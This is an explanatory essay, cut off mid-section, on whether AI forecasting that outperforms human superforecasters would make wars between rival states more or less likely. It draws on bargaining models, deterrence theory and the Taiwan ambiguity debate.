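# Superhuman AI forecasting as a source of strategic instability

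## What forecasting, deterrence and strategic stability mean

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have no strong reason to strike first in a crisis or to build up weapons quickly. It depends on the weapons and on what each government expects about whether the other side would fight, who would win, and which side will be stronger in ten years. Governments have long based these expectations on the work of diplomats, spies and analysts. They can now also use AI systems that estimate the probability of world events, which have become about as accurate as the best human forecasters and may become much more accurate. Whether greater accuracy would make war more or less likely is an open question, and answering it requires some ideas about how to score forecasts and why states fight.

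### Probability forecasts and the Brier score

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a precisely worded event with a deadline, such as a 0.2 chance that two named countries exchange fire before 1 July. Numbers are useful because people can interpret the same words differently. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to assess a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the chiefs thought the chance of success was roughly 30 percent but told Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly took the phrase to mean something better.

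People who give a probability for a one-off event, such as an invasion, usually mean it as a degree of belief given the evidence, though many others doubt that such an event can have a probability at all. On this view, a single forecast of 0.8 is neither right nor wrong, whatever happens next, but a long run of forecasts will show whether the forecaster's beliefs deserve attention.

The standard way to score a long run comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed taking the gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squaring it, and averaging over all the questions. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. The same forecast for an event that does not happen scores 0.64. Lower is better, zero is perfect, and someone who answers 0.5 to everything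 gets 0.25. (Brier's own formula adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so its values are twice those of the one-term version used in these examples.)

Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs, and squaring the error achieves this. If a forecaster believes an event has a 0.7 chance, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Reporting 1.0 gives 0.30, and any other number besides 0.7 also does worse on average.

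In Brier's worked example, ten forecasts covered a stretch in which it rained three times. A forecaster with no skill at telling wet from dry occasions would have done best by saying 0.3 every time, for a one-term score of 0.21. The actual forecasts did better, scoring about 0.095. The 0.3 is the base rate, which is how often an event of a given kind happens, before considering any evidence about the case at hand. A forecaster who always says 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, because calibration only requires that events happen as often as their forecast probabilities imply, so that, for example, events given a probability of 0.3 happen about 30 percent of the time. But those forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A skilled forecaster also has to move away from the base rate, towards 0 or 1, on the right occasions.

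This matters for forecasting war because wars are rare. Suppose that 2 in 100 crises of some type end in war. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.02 every time will get a Brier score of about 0.02, far better than the rain forecasts, without identifying a single dangerous crisis. Brier scores therefore compare forecasters fairly only when they answer the same questions, and a good average can hide a complete failure on the few cases that matter most.

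### Superforecasters and AI forecasters

Between 2011 and 2015 the research arm of the US intelligence community ran four large forecasting tournaments, with questions on elections, negotiations, pandemics and economic shocks. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 events from thousands of volunteers. At the end of each year it called the top 2 percent "superforecasters", and the word now covers anyone whose measured record is among the most accurate in large tournaments. Luck explains some, but not most, of any one year's ranking. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the correlation between a forecaster's accuracy in one year and the next was 0.65, and superforecasters typically stayed in the top group.

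Mellers and colleagues credit the project's results to gifted individuals, but also to training in probabilistic reasoning, teamwork, and a formula for pooling answers that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. The formula could then move the pooled probability closer to 0 or 1, on the reasoning that a group knows more than its average answer reflects. The human standard for a machine to beat is therefore the pooled forecast of a team of top forecasters, which is much harder to beat than a lone expert.

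An AI forecaster is usually a language model with search tools and a fixed series of working steps. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog post, Scott Alexander asked one built by the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system split the work among several copies of the model and read web pages on vaccines and air cleaning. After five minutes it returned a probability of 7 percent with 212 sources, for $8. A rival system gave 8.8 percent and a human superforecaster 5 to 10 percent. These forecasts are close, but nobody can check their accuracy until 2040. The price matters more than the agreement, because a human team would have needed weeks and tens of thousands of dollars.

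### Three meanings of "superhuman"

For strategic purposes, forecasting is superhuman when it is clearly more accurate than the best human teams on the same questions. Even by this standard, people use "superhuman forecasting" for three abilities that may not arrive together.

One threshold for superhuman forecasting is beating people on public tournament questions, which have short deadlines, clear answers and evidence that anyone can look up. AI forecasters are close to this threshold but have not clearly crossed it. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported likely parity. On 1 December, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a human lead too small to be statistically significant.

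A rival government's secret decisions, such as whether to order an invasion or back down when threatened, are hard to predict because the government hides the relevant evidence and may falsify it. Its leader may also not have decided yet. Forecasts of these decisions are hard to score too, since outsiders may never learn how close a government came to giving an order that it did not give.

Forecasters may also try to predict shifts in national power, such as whether one country's economy and armed forces will overtake another's within twenty years. Much of the evidence is public, but the answers come so late that no forecaster, human or machine, can build a long track record. Alexander notes that little data exists on long-term, society-wide questions. By November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thought that AI matched or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions,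 but that researchers still had to learn how its performance declines on other kinds.

Tournament results are therefore weak evidence about the abilities that would most affect war and peace. Between rivals, absolute accuracy may matter less than a forecasting advantage, which is one side's ability to forecast more accurately than the other.

Forecasting is also separate from deciding. An AI forecaster might estimate a 30% chance of an attack next week. A government could respond by telephoning the other capital, dispersing its bombers or striking first, depending on what it values and how much it trusts the forecast. A state that let a machine launch weapons would run a different kind of risk, however accurate the machine's forecasts were.

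### Deterrence and stability

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from an action by convincing it that the action will fail or bring it more harm than benefit. Between nuclear powers, deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, two specialists in technology and national security, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast how states protect that ability. The United States spreads its weapons over land-based missiles, submarines and bombers; Britain relies on submarines alone; Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks. As long as both sides can retaliate, a first strike is suicidal. Contests between such states then depend less on who has more weapons than on resolve, a state's willingness to accept the losses of fighting over an issue.

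Much writing on AI and nuclear weapons concerns the possibility that AI could threaten second-strike capability by combining sonar, satellite radar and magnetic readings to find submarines at sea. This has little to do with forecasting. The submarine already has a location, and the physics of seawater limits the search for it. A forecaster estimates events that have not happened yet, such as whether the submarine's government would order it to fire. The two tasks overlap in places, such as guessing where a truck will drive next, but a state could be excellent at one and poor at the other.

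The economist Thomas Schelling recalls in the foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013) that the word "stability" came into nuclear strategy from physics, where a stable equilibrium is one that recovers after a disturbance. In the late 1950s, American analysts realised that forces meant for retaliation could invite attack if an enemy thought it could destroy them before launch, especially if the enemy also feared that they were about to be used against it. The United States responded by keeping some bombers in the air, putting quick-launching missiles in hardened silos and sending others to sea in submarines. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that he was pleased to see the Soviets protecting their forces too, some senators asked why he did not prefer a vulnerable enemy. He answered that the Soviets would not think of attacking unless they believed they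 were vulnerable to attack.

Crisis stability exists when neither side in a crisis would gain by striking first. Arms-race stability exists when neither side has a strong incentive to build up weapons quickly. Strategic stability combines the two, and New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area* describes this nuclear-specific definition as the most common among specialists. Some officials and scholars use the term far more loosely, to mean any absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers or even harmonious relations in general. James Acton, in a chapter of Colby and Gerson, proposes a narrower definition that counts only incentives arising from fear of the other side's first strike. That is too narrow for the study of forecasting, because a forecast could make a first strike attractive for other reasons, for instance by indicating that the victim would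 not retaliate.

Acton's chapter is more helpful on timing. A government that fears for its forces may fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours or build more of them over years, and Acton treats these as the same phenomenon at different speeds. In October 1969 China's defence minister, Lin Biao, ordered a nuclear alert because he believed a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent, but no attack came. In 1962 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, learned that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer, which was part of the reason he sent missiles to Cuba. Both men acted on expectations about a rival. Yet Cold War models of stability were mostly based on what analysts could measure, such as the hardness of silos and the accuracy of missiles, and left out misperception and bad advice.

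Pre-emptive strikes and preventive wars need to be distinguished because forecasts of different things would prompt them. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, separate them by what the attacker fears. A state launches a pre-emptive strike because it believes the other side is about to attack, and it starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later.

### The bargaining model of war

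Explanations of why rational governments fight, even though war harms both sides, usually start with a model by the political scientist James Fearon. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) treats war as a costly lottery over something that two states could otherwise divide, such as territory.

Suppose states A and B dispute a stake worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A will accept any peaceful share above 0.5, and B will accept any share above 0.3, which leaves A less than 0.7. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to a war, and these splits make up the bargaining range. In general, if A wins with probability p and the costs are c_A and c_B, the range runs from p − c_A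 to p + c_B, and its width is the sum of the two costs.

Costs in this model are measured relative to the value of what is at stake. A state that cares intensely about an island has a low cost even if it expects heavy losses, so the model represents strong resolve as a small c. If B's cost fell from 0.1 to 0.02, the top of the range would drop from 0.7 to 0.62, and B would go to war over a demand for 0.65 that it would previously have accepted.

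The result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the states can divide the stake or make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere. Fearon also sets aside irrational leaders and leaders who collect the gains of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, though real wars have had both. The model is useful because it implies that a deal both sides prefer to war nearly always exists, so anyone explaining a war has to identify what kept them from reaching it.

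Two failures matter most for forecasting. The first occurs when one side has private information about its own strength, costs or resolve and is tempted to bluff about it. The second, a commitment problem, occurs when the sides fail to reach a deal because one will later be able, and tempted, to break it. An AI forecaster could affect the first by estimating a rival's p and c today, and the second by estimating what p will be in ten years.

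### Four views

Optimists argue that better forecasts prevent wars, because rivals who can estimate each other's strength and resolve are more likely to reach a settlement that both prefer to war. Others fear that accurate forecasts will give states new reasons to attack or coerce, by showing them which opponent will back down or which one will soon be too strong to fight. A third group worries that leaders may act on forecasts that are stated confidently but wrong. Sceptics expect little to change, and some doubt the premise of superhuman forecasting. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events.

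## The case that better forecasts make war rarer

A common explanation of war is that two governments fight because they disagree about who would win or which of them would give way first. On this view, if an AI forecaster could predict both accurately, and both governments believed the predictions, they would have less reason to fight.

### Disagreement as a cause of war

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey made disagreement central to *The Causes of War* (1973). He compared diplomats to merchants who trade in boundaries, spheres of influence and commercial concessions. Each has a price in mind, and when the two sides disagree about their bargaining power, their prices can be too far apart for a deal. Baliga and Sjöström repeat one of Blainey's examples, from before the First World War. British leaders expected to win because Britain was the leading financial power, while German leaders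 expected to win because of their military technology and strategy. Each side could have known all about the other's advantage and still disagreed about which advantage would decide the war.

Blainey also described rulers who misjudged whether anyone would resist them. Louis XIV in 1701, Frederick the Great in 1740 and Joseph II of Austria in 1778 all moved into territory they wanted. Each expected either no war or a short, victorious one, but hard fighting followed.

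In the bargaining model, disagreement about who would win a war can rule out a settlement. Suppose A believes it would win with probability 0.8, B believes A's chance is only 0.4, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the disputed prize by fighting. A will refuse any share below 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and B will concede no more than 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so no division satisfies both. If a forecaster persuaded both governments that the true figure was 0.6, A would accept anything above 0.5 and B would concede up to 0.7. A deal is possible whenever A's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that chance by less than the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

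Governments cannot settle their disagreement about who would win a war simply by talking, since each is tempted to bluff. Fearon cites a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which implies that rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot knowingly keep different estimates of the same event, because each has to treat the other's estimate as evidence and revise their own. On this reasoning, when rational rivals still disagree about who would win, at least one of them is withholding information.

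Fearon's historical example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese military, possibly because the Japanese army deliberately concealed its abilities. The British, who had recently become Japan's allies, judged it more accurately. Optimists hope an AI forecaster could have given the Russians an estimate close to the British one without relying on what Japan chose to reveal.

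In a more recent case, most analysts in February 2022 expected Russia to defeat Ukraine quickly (Debs 2024). Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities on a widely used index, yet its attack on Kyiv failed and the war was still going on two years later. *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs 2024) uses a formal model to explain how two rational governments of such unequal strength can both expect to do well. The stronger government makes a harsh demand, hoping that its opponent will collapse in the first battle and that it will never need to make concessions. The weaker government refuses, hoping to survive that battle and then find that its enemy lacks the resolve to continue.

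To prevent a war of this kind, a forecaster would have to estimate both the chance of an early collapse and the stronger side's staying power. Human experts judged the chance of collapse badly in 2022, so a better forecaster could have improved on their estimates a lot. But both estimates depend on morale, leadership and will, and a good record in public tournaments is only weak evidence of skill at judging these.

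### The crystal ball effect

A forecaster could also prevent war by showing leaders how much harm it would do. In *Living with Nuclear Weapons* (1983), the Harvard Nuclear Study Group imagined giving the leaders of August 1914 a crystal ball that showed them Europe in 1918. By then the war had killed millions of people, and the German, Austrian and Russian emperors had lost their thrones. The group thought leaders who had seen this would have stopped. The group argued that nuclear weapons have a "crystal ball effect", because any leader can picture what would happen if they were used. Accurate AI forecasts might also deter leaders from conventional wars, whose consequences are harder to imagine.

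This effect can occur even when the two sides disagree about who would win. In the example above, suppose A still believes its chance of winning is 0.8 and B still believes A's chance is 0.4, but both learn that war would cost them 0.25 each instead of 0.1. A will now accept any share above 0.55 and B will concede up to 0.65, so they can settle even though each still thinks the other is badly wrong about A's chance of winning.

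The example of 1914 makes the argument look stronger than it is, however, because nearly every government that entered that war had reason to regret it. With an accurate forecast in 1740, Frederick the Great would have foreseen years of hard fighting, but also that Prussia would keep Silesia, the province he seized. Foresight discourages attackers who would lose or would win only with ruinous losses, but it may encourage others. It also adds least to deterrence between nuclear powers, where war would be worst, because they already expect a nuclear war to be a catastrophe.

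### Evidence from spy satellites

Nobody has observed how governments behave when they have superhuman forecasts, so the closest evidence comes from older technologies that made rivals easier to assess. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) examined pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 and found that a pair was significantly less likely to enter a militarised dispute with high casualties if either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites. The effect was especially strong when both had them.

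In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the political scientists Early and Gartzke argue that most spying works only while it stays secret, because a government that discovers a spy or a compromised computer closes the leak. Satellites keep working even when everyone knows about them, so an attacker knows it has lost the advantage of surprise, and a defender has less need to plan for striking first. They also argue that an advantage both sides can see tends to produce concessions, while one that depends on secrecy is mainly useful in an attack. If they are right, a forecast that both governments can read would do more for peace than an equally accurate one that only one government can read.

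Early and Gartzke's result held after they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. But their study was observational. The states that could build spy satellites during the Cold War were unusual in many ways, and several had nuclear weapons, so statistical controls may not fully isolate the satellites' effect. The data also include only about a decade in which good commercial imagery was widely available. And satellites mostly show where forces are, which is easier to establish than what a government will decide to do with them.

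The researchers acknowledged the last point in January 2022, as Russian troops gathered around Ukraine. They wrote in Good Authority, a political science website, that satellites reveal the "what" of international affairs but not the "why". They still thought that the loss of surprise would make a large invasion costlier and might make Vladimir Putin hesitate. Russia invaded the following month. In a later article for 360info, a news service for academic writers, they wrote that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails, just as some people commit crimes in front of security cameras.

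Russia's invasion of Ukraine is one war, so it cannot refute a statistical tendency. But the United States and Britain had publicly warned of the invasion and in several instances correctly predicted how, when and where Russia would attack. This forced Russian commanders to adjust their plans but did not stop them. A correct forecast of Ukraine's resistance might have stopped them, if Moscow had believed it. The case that better forecasts make war rarer therefore depends on forecasters accurately predicting how a war would go, and on the prospective attacker believing them.

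Gartzke had argued more generally in an earlier article, *War Is in the Error Term*, that if uncertainty causes wars, outsiders who know no more than the governments involved cannot tell which crises will end in fighting. To do so, an AI forecaster would have to find evidence the leaders lacked or reason better from the evidence they had. That evidence or reasoning would be valuable to the leaders too, and sharing it with them might well prevent the predicted war.

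### Forecasts that both sides share

Mediators already do some of what optimists want from AI. In 1990 Robert Gates, then the US deputy national security adviser, travelled to Pakistan and India during a crisis over Kashmir. According to a historical account cited in *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021), the mission succeeded because Gates persuaded both governments that war would harm them and promised to use American spy satellites to tell each whether the other was complying.

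AI forecasters could provide this kind of help cheaply and continuously. They might estimate the chance that a partner will break an agreement, suggest compensation for whichever side loses from a change, and flag problems early enough to renegotiate. States could then rely on short agreements that they revise often, and admit partners they now exclude as too risky. Peaceful settlements would become more attractive compared with war.

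All this assumes that rivals would trust the same forecaster. Each might instead build its own and dismiss the other's as propaganda, especially if it is hard to see how the other's system reached its answer. If the two forecasters disagreed, the governments could remain as far apart as before and become more confident in their positions.

### How a better forecast can cause a war

A forecast can make war more likely even when a government has good reason to trust it. Suppose again that A would win a war with probability 0.6 at a cost of 0.1, so fighting is worth 0.5 to A. B's cost is either 0.05 or 0.25, and only B knows which. A makes one demand, and B must accept it or fight.

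If B's cost of war is low, B values war at 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35 and will let A have up to 0.65. If B's cost is high, B values war at only 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 and will let A have up to 0.85. A can demand 0.65, which B will accept in either case, or 0.85, which leads to war if B's cost is low. If q is the probability that B's cost is high, demanding 0.85 gives A an average of 0.85q + 0.5(1 − q), where 0.5 is A's payoff from war. This exceeds 0.65 when q is greater than 3/7, or about 43 percent.

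At q = 0.4, A plays safe and there is no war. Suppose A now has a forecaster that identifies B's type correctly 80 percent of the time, whichever type B is. When the forecast indicates a high cost, the probability that B's cost really is high rises to 0.32/0.44, or about 73 percent, and A gambles. In 12 percent of all cases, the forecast wrongly indicates a high cost, A gambles, and war follows. A perfect forecast would return the probability of war to zero.

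At q = 0.6, the same forecaster reduces the risk of war from 40 percent to 8 percent. Without the forecaster, A gambles every time, and war follows whenever B's cost is low. With it, A moderates its demand when the forecast indicates a low cost.

| How often the forecast is right | Risk of war if B's cost is high with probability 0.4 | Risk of war if B's cost is high with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
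| No forecast | 0% | 40% |
| 60% | 24% | 40% |
| 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 95% | 3% | 2% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the cautious case, the risk of war is highest when the forecaster is just accurate enough for A to act on, which means correct about 53 percent of the time. Every improvement beyond that lowers the risk, so optimists can argue for making mediocre forecasters better. But A has no reason to wait for a better forecaster. Using the 80 percent forecaster raises A's average gain from 0.65 to about 0.70 even after counting the wars, so a self-interested government would accept a 12 percent chance of war that it did not face before.

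Whether better forecasts help depends partly on how governments behave without them. They help most where leaders already take reckless gambles, but can do harm where ignorance has been keeping leaders careful, as may well be the case between nuclear powers.

War in this example also depends on A's power to make a final demand. Baliga and Sjöström show that when only costs or preferences are hidden, dividing the stake in proportion to military strength is better than war for everyone. Here a mediator could propose 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B without forecasting B's cost, and A and either type of B would prefer this to fighting.

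### When military strength is hidden

Proportional division fails when the sides do not know their relative strength. A strong state will insist on a large share, but if claiming to be strong were enough to get one, a weak state would make the same claim. The only way to discourage bluffing is to attach some risk of war to the larger share. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that when uncertainty about strength is large compared with the costs of fighting, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace.

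Their formula offers some of the best theoretical support for the view that better forecasts make war rarer. Suppose each side privately knows its own strength, and A's chance of victory could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 depending on those strengths. If the two sides' combined losses from war would be 0.2, every bargaining procedure leaves at least a 25 percent chance of war. If better information narrowed the range to between 0.3 and 0.7, there would be a settlement that both states would accept instead of fighting, however strong each was. The forecaster therefore only has to make the remaining uncertainty small compared with the losses from war, not eliminate it.

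However, the path to that point may not be smooth. Fey's *Learning to Fight* (2015) studies a state, A, that does not know its chance of winning and initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its opponent, B, knows the true figure. Before making its demand, A receives noisy evidence, such as the result of a skirmish or an intelligence report, that is more likely to be favorable if A is strong.

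If war does each side damage worth 0.1 of the stake, then without any news, A demands 0.9 of the stake and the chance of war is 80 percent. The chance is this high because A knows almost nothing and war does little damage. After good news, A raises its demand only slightly, to about 0.92, while B is now more likely to be weak, so the risk of war falls to 67 percent. After bad news, A cuts its demand to 0.7, but B is now likely to be strong enough to refuse even that, and the risk rises to 84 percent. Bad news raises the risk whenever the total damage to both sides is worth less than a quarter of the stake.

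Earlier work had suggested that reducing uncertainty lowers the risk of war, and Fey explains why the results differ. Previous models narrowed a state's range of estimates but held the average fixed. Real evidence also moves the average, and the state changes its demand in response.

Optimists reply first that access to news lowers the risk of war on average, even though some news raises it. In Fey's example, good and bad news are equally likely, so the risk averages about 76 percent (the mean of 67 and 84), which is below the original 80. This holds in the one-signal model unless the total cost of war approaches the value of the whole stake. Their second reply is that the risk falls to zero as the number of signals grows, which Fey also proves.

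The second reply is weaker than it looks, because "enough" evidence may be a great deal. With five signals and total costs below about 0.12, there is at least a one-in-six chance that A receives signals that make war more likely than if it had received none. For any fixed number of signals k, Fey can find costs low enough to make this chance at least k/(k + 1). AI forecasters would therefore have to be very accurate before optimists could rely on the limit, and even more accurate when leaders expect a war to have low costs.

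### Governments that learn about themselves

A government might use an AI forecaster to study its own armed forces before negotiating. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models this kind of study, with secret exercises and weapons tests as examples. It mentions Russia's 1999 Zapad exercises, which were held partly to assess how aggressive Russian foreign policy should be.

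In this model, neither state initially knows how strong the responding state is. The responder can spend resources to find out in secret, and the other state then makes a final offer without knowing whether the responder has learned anything. If learning takes too many resources, both states stay equally uninformed and peace holds. But an offer just good enough for an uninformed responder to accept also gives it the strongest reason to check whether it could do better by fighting.

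Suppose the responder's chance of victory lies somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and each side would lose about 19 percent of the stake by fighting. If learning that chance would use up more than 6.25 percent of the stake, nobody learns it and there is no war. Just below that threshold, the responder usually learns it, and the risk of war jumps to nearly 40 percent. As learning takes a smaller share of the stake, the proposer makes more generous offers, and the risk declines to 25 percent. It never returns to zero, because a responder that has learned its strength still sometimes finds the offer too low.

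Easier forecasting may not automatically bring peace. If it suddenly became much easier for states to learn their own strength, rivals could go from shared ignorance straight to the conditions in which the risk of war is highest. Optimists reply that secrecy causes the harm. If the proposer saw the same forecast as the responder, it could match its offer to the responder's true strength and avoid war. Gibilisco and colleagues also find cases in which private learning prevents a war, because a state discovers that it is weaker than it thought and accepts an offer it would otherwise have rejected.

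Self-knowledge seems to help even more in brinkmanship, where two states keep escalating until one concedes or a disaster that neither controls strikes them both. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) models such crises with and without each state knowing how much it would gain by prevailing. In one comparison, conceding safely is worth 1, and the extra benefit of prevailing could be anything from 0 to 10. The chance of a peaceful ending is 29 percent when neither state knows its own benefit and 53 percent when each privately knows its own. If the benefit can be no more than 1, the chance rises less, from 80 to 87 percent.

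Better information on both sides can make disaster less likely because a confrontation ends as soon as either side gives up. A state that learns it has little to gain will concede early, and this outweighs the extra stubbornness of a state that learns it has a lot to gain. If the two states start out alike, a small improvement in only one side's information reduces the risk half as much as improving both. But if they start out unequal, it can make disaster more likely.

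In Sorokin and Winter's model, states make no offers, so no state can respond to new information by demanding more. This largely explains why their result is much more hopeful than Gibilisco and colleagues'. Real crises usually mix bargaining with brinkmanship, and the same forecast could make a government more willing to concede in one respect and less willing in another.

### The incentive to stay unpredictable

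Many of the optimist's replies depend on forecasters becoming very accurate, and governments have reasons to prevent that. In the demand example with q = 0.4, B gets 0.35 when A cannot tell B's type. If A has a perfect forecast, high-cost B gets only 0.15, and B's average falls to 0.27. There is no war in either case, but B would give up as much as 0.08 of the stake to keep A from learning its type.

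*Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) shows that this kind of motive can create uncertainty where none existed. In its models, two states start with no private information, invest in their armed forces, and then bargain, going to war if bargaining fails. Each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its exact military capacity, even though this creates a risk of war. Meirowitz and Sartori think this helps explain why governments spend so much on secrecy and so often disagree about the balance of power.

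*Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) similarly reports that greater uncertainty makes fighting between a government and rebels more likely once the government is willing to risk war rather than pay whatever would guarantee peace. Yet the rebels have an incentive to increase uncertainty, because it benefits them even when no war breaks out.

An optimist can answer that secrecy is already hard to keep, and that AI could make it much harder. A government can make its next arms programme unpredictable by choosing it at random, but once it starts building, it has to hire workers, buy materials and train crews. A forecaster that pieced together the traces of this activity would leave rivals with less to guess about.

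Better forecasts may reduce the uncertainty that leads to war more in some rivalries than in others. Military capability and resolve are hard to measure and fairly easy to fake, and a government that knew which evidence a forecaster relied on could stage that evidence. A small state facing a great power may lack the means to do this, so better forecasts could remove much of the uncertainty between them. But two great powers could each invest in deception as fast as the other invested in prediction. If so, forecasting would help least between the rivals whose wars would be most destructive.

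Some wars also have little to do with mistaken estimates. A dictator who needs a foreign enemy to silence opposition at home may start a war while expecting to lose it. Two governments may agree about both the present balance of power and a coming shift in it, and an accurate forecast of that shift may be the declining side's reason to attack.

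## The case that forecasts weaken deterrence by revealing who will not fight

Doubt about a rival's resolve, which optimists treat as a cause of war, also prevents attacks. Governments promise to defend more than they would fight for, and their promises often work because a challenger cannot tell which ones they would keep. If an AI forecaster could predict this, the challenger would know what it could seize without starting a war.

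### Seven issues out of ten

Suppose a challenger gains 1 by seizing something if nobody resists, and loses 4 if the defender fights. If the chance of resistance is r, the seizure is worth (1 − r) − 4r on average, which is negative once r exceeds 20 percent. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) gives the general rule. If the challenger would lose X times as much from resistance as it hopes to gain, a threat works when the chance that the defender will carry it out is above 1/(1 + X). The threat can therefore work even if the challenger is unsure whether the defender will fight.

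Now suppose the two states dispute ten similar reefs, and the defender would fight over three of them. If the challenger doesn't know which three, it faces a 30 percent chance of resistance at each reef and would lose 0.5 on average by trying to take one, so it leaves all ten alone. If it could identify the three, it would take the other seven without a fight.

If the forecaster is equally accurate for both kinds of reef, the challenger will start acting on its forecasts once they are correct about 63 percent of the time.

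| How often the forecast is right | Reefs taken without a fight | Fights | Challenger's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast, or 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 4.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 5.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 6.3 | 0.3 | 5.1 |
| 100% | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Beyond that point, more accurate forecasts lead to fewer fights but larger losses for the defender. With a perfect forecaster, there are no more wars than with none, but the defender loses seven of the ten reefs. An assessment of forecasting therefore has to measure separately how often states fight and how much they give up under threat. Most of the optimists' case concerns how often states fight.

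The extent of the harm from coercion without war is debatable. The defender loses only what it was unwilling to fight for, and perhaps should never have claimed to protect. But the people who live in a disputed territory may care about it far more than the ally that promised to defend them. Concessions can also strengthen the challenger and lead to further demands, which Baliga and Sjöström call Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. And a defender that has lost seven reefs without a fight may start to arm, or decide to go to war over the eighth.

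### Seizures too small to fight over

A challenger can also divide one large prize into pieces. Schelling noted that a defender is especially likely to tolerate aggression that comes in "moderate bites", because no single bite seems worth a war.

Uncertainty limits this tactic too, since the challenger does not know how much territory it can take before the defender fights. Suppose the limit could be anything from none of a territory to all of it, with every value equally likely, and the challenger would lose as much in a fight as the whole territory is worth. Then no seizure is worth attempting, because the expected loss from a fight always exceeds the expected gain. A challenger that could forecast the limit would take exactly that much, which is half the territory on average.

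States already look for such limits by trial and error. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan* describes an escalating Chinese "grey zone" campaign of hostile acts short of armed attack, including flights into Taiwan's air defence zone and expanding coast guard operations. Each response to these acts may help Beijing judge what it could do next. A good forecaster might provide the same information without the risk of testing the limit.

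### Strategic ambiguity over Taiwan

The United States neither commits to fighting for Taiwan nor rules it out. This policy, known as strategic ambiguity, is meant to discourage Beijing from invading and Taipei from declaring independence in the expectation of American help. *Neither Selling Out Taiwan nor Backing It* (Yang Hongji, 2026), a column for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, describes ambiguity as a way for Washington to keep control of the decision.

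Schelling saw a weakness in threats that leave a government free to decide whether to respond. The challenger can guess that the government would prefer to stay out once the territory was lost. Schelling thought that keeping an enemy guessing can make sense, but not if the enemy is only guessing about the government's own motives.

A forecaster can use evidence about motives. After visiting Beijing in May 2026, President Trump described arms sales to Taiwan as a bargaining chip and said he did not want to fight a war 9,500 miles away, according to *Do Trump's Remarks Mean a Major Shift in Taiwan Policy?* (2026) from the Chinese outlet Phoenix. The former US diplomat Chas Freeman told Phoenix it was too early to call this a major shift, but said strategic ambiguity was turning into strategic hesitation. Arab News' *Taiwan needs US weapons for self-defense as threat from China grows* (2026)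 reported in June that a $14 billion arms package was still unresolved. Yet in September the US ambassador to China said the American position had "absolutely not" changed. Brookings' *Repairing America's signaling on Taiwan* argues that a consistent posture would protect American interests better.

Such mixed evidence leaves room for disagreement, which ambiguity depends on. But a better forecast would weaken deterrence only if it lowered Beijing's estimate of the chance of American intervention enough to make an invasion seem worth the risk. In the reef example, a fall from 30 to 15 percent would remove the deterrent, but a fall from 50 to 30 percent would not. If Beijing stood to lose 19 times as much in a war with the United States as it hoped to gain by invading, even a 5 percent chance of intervention would deter it. Few forecasters could justify an estimate below 5 percent for a decision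 that no president has had to make. Ambiguity is therefore most vulnerable to forecasting in smaller disputes, where the challenger has less to lose and a threat must be more believable to work.

### Threats that leave something to chance

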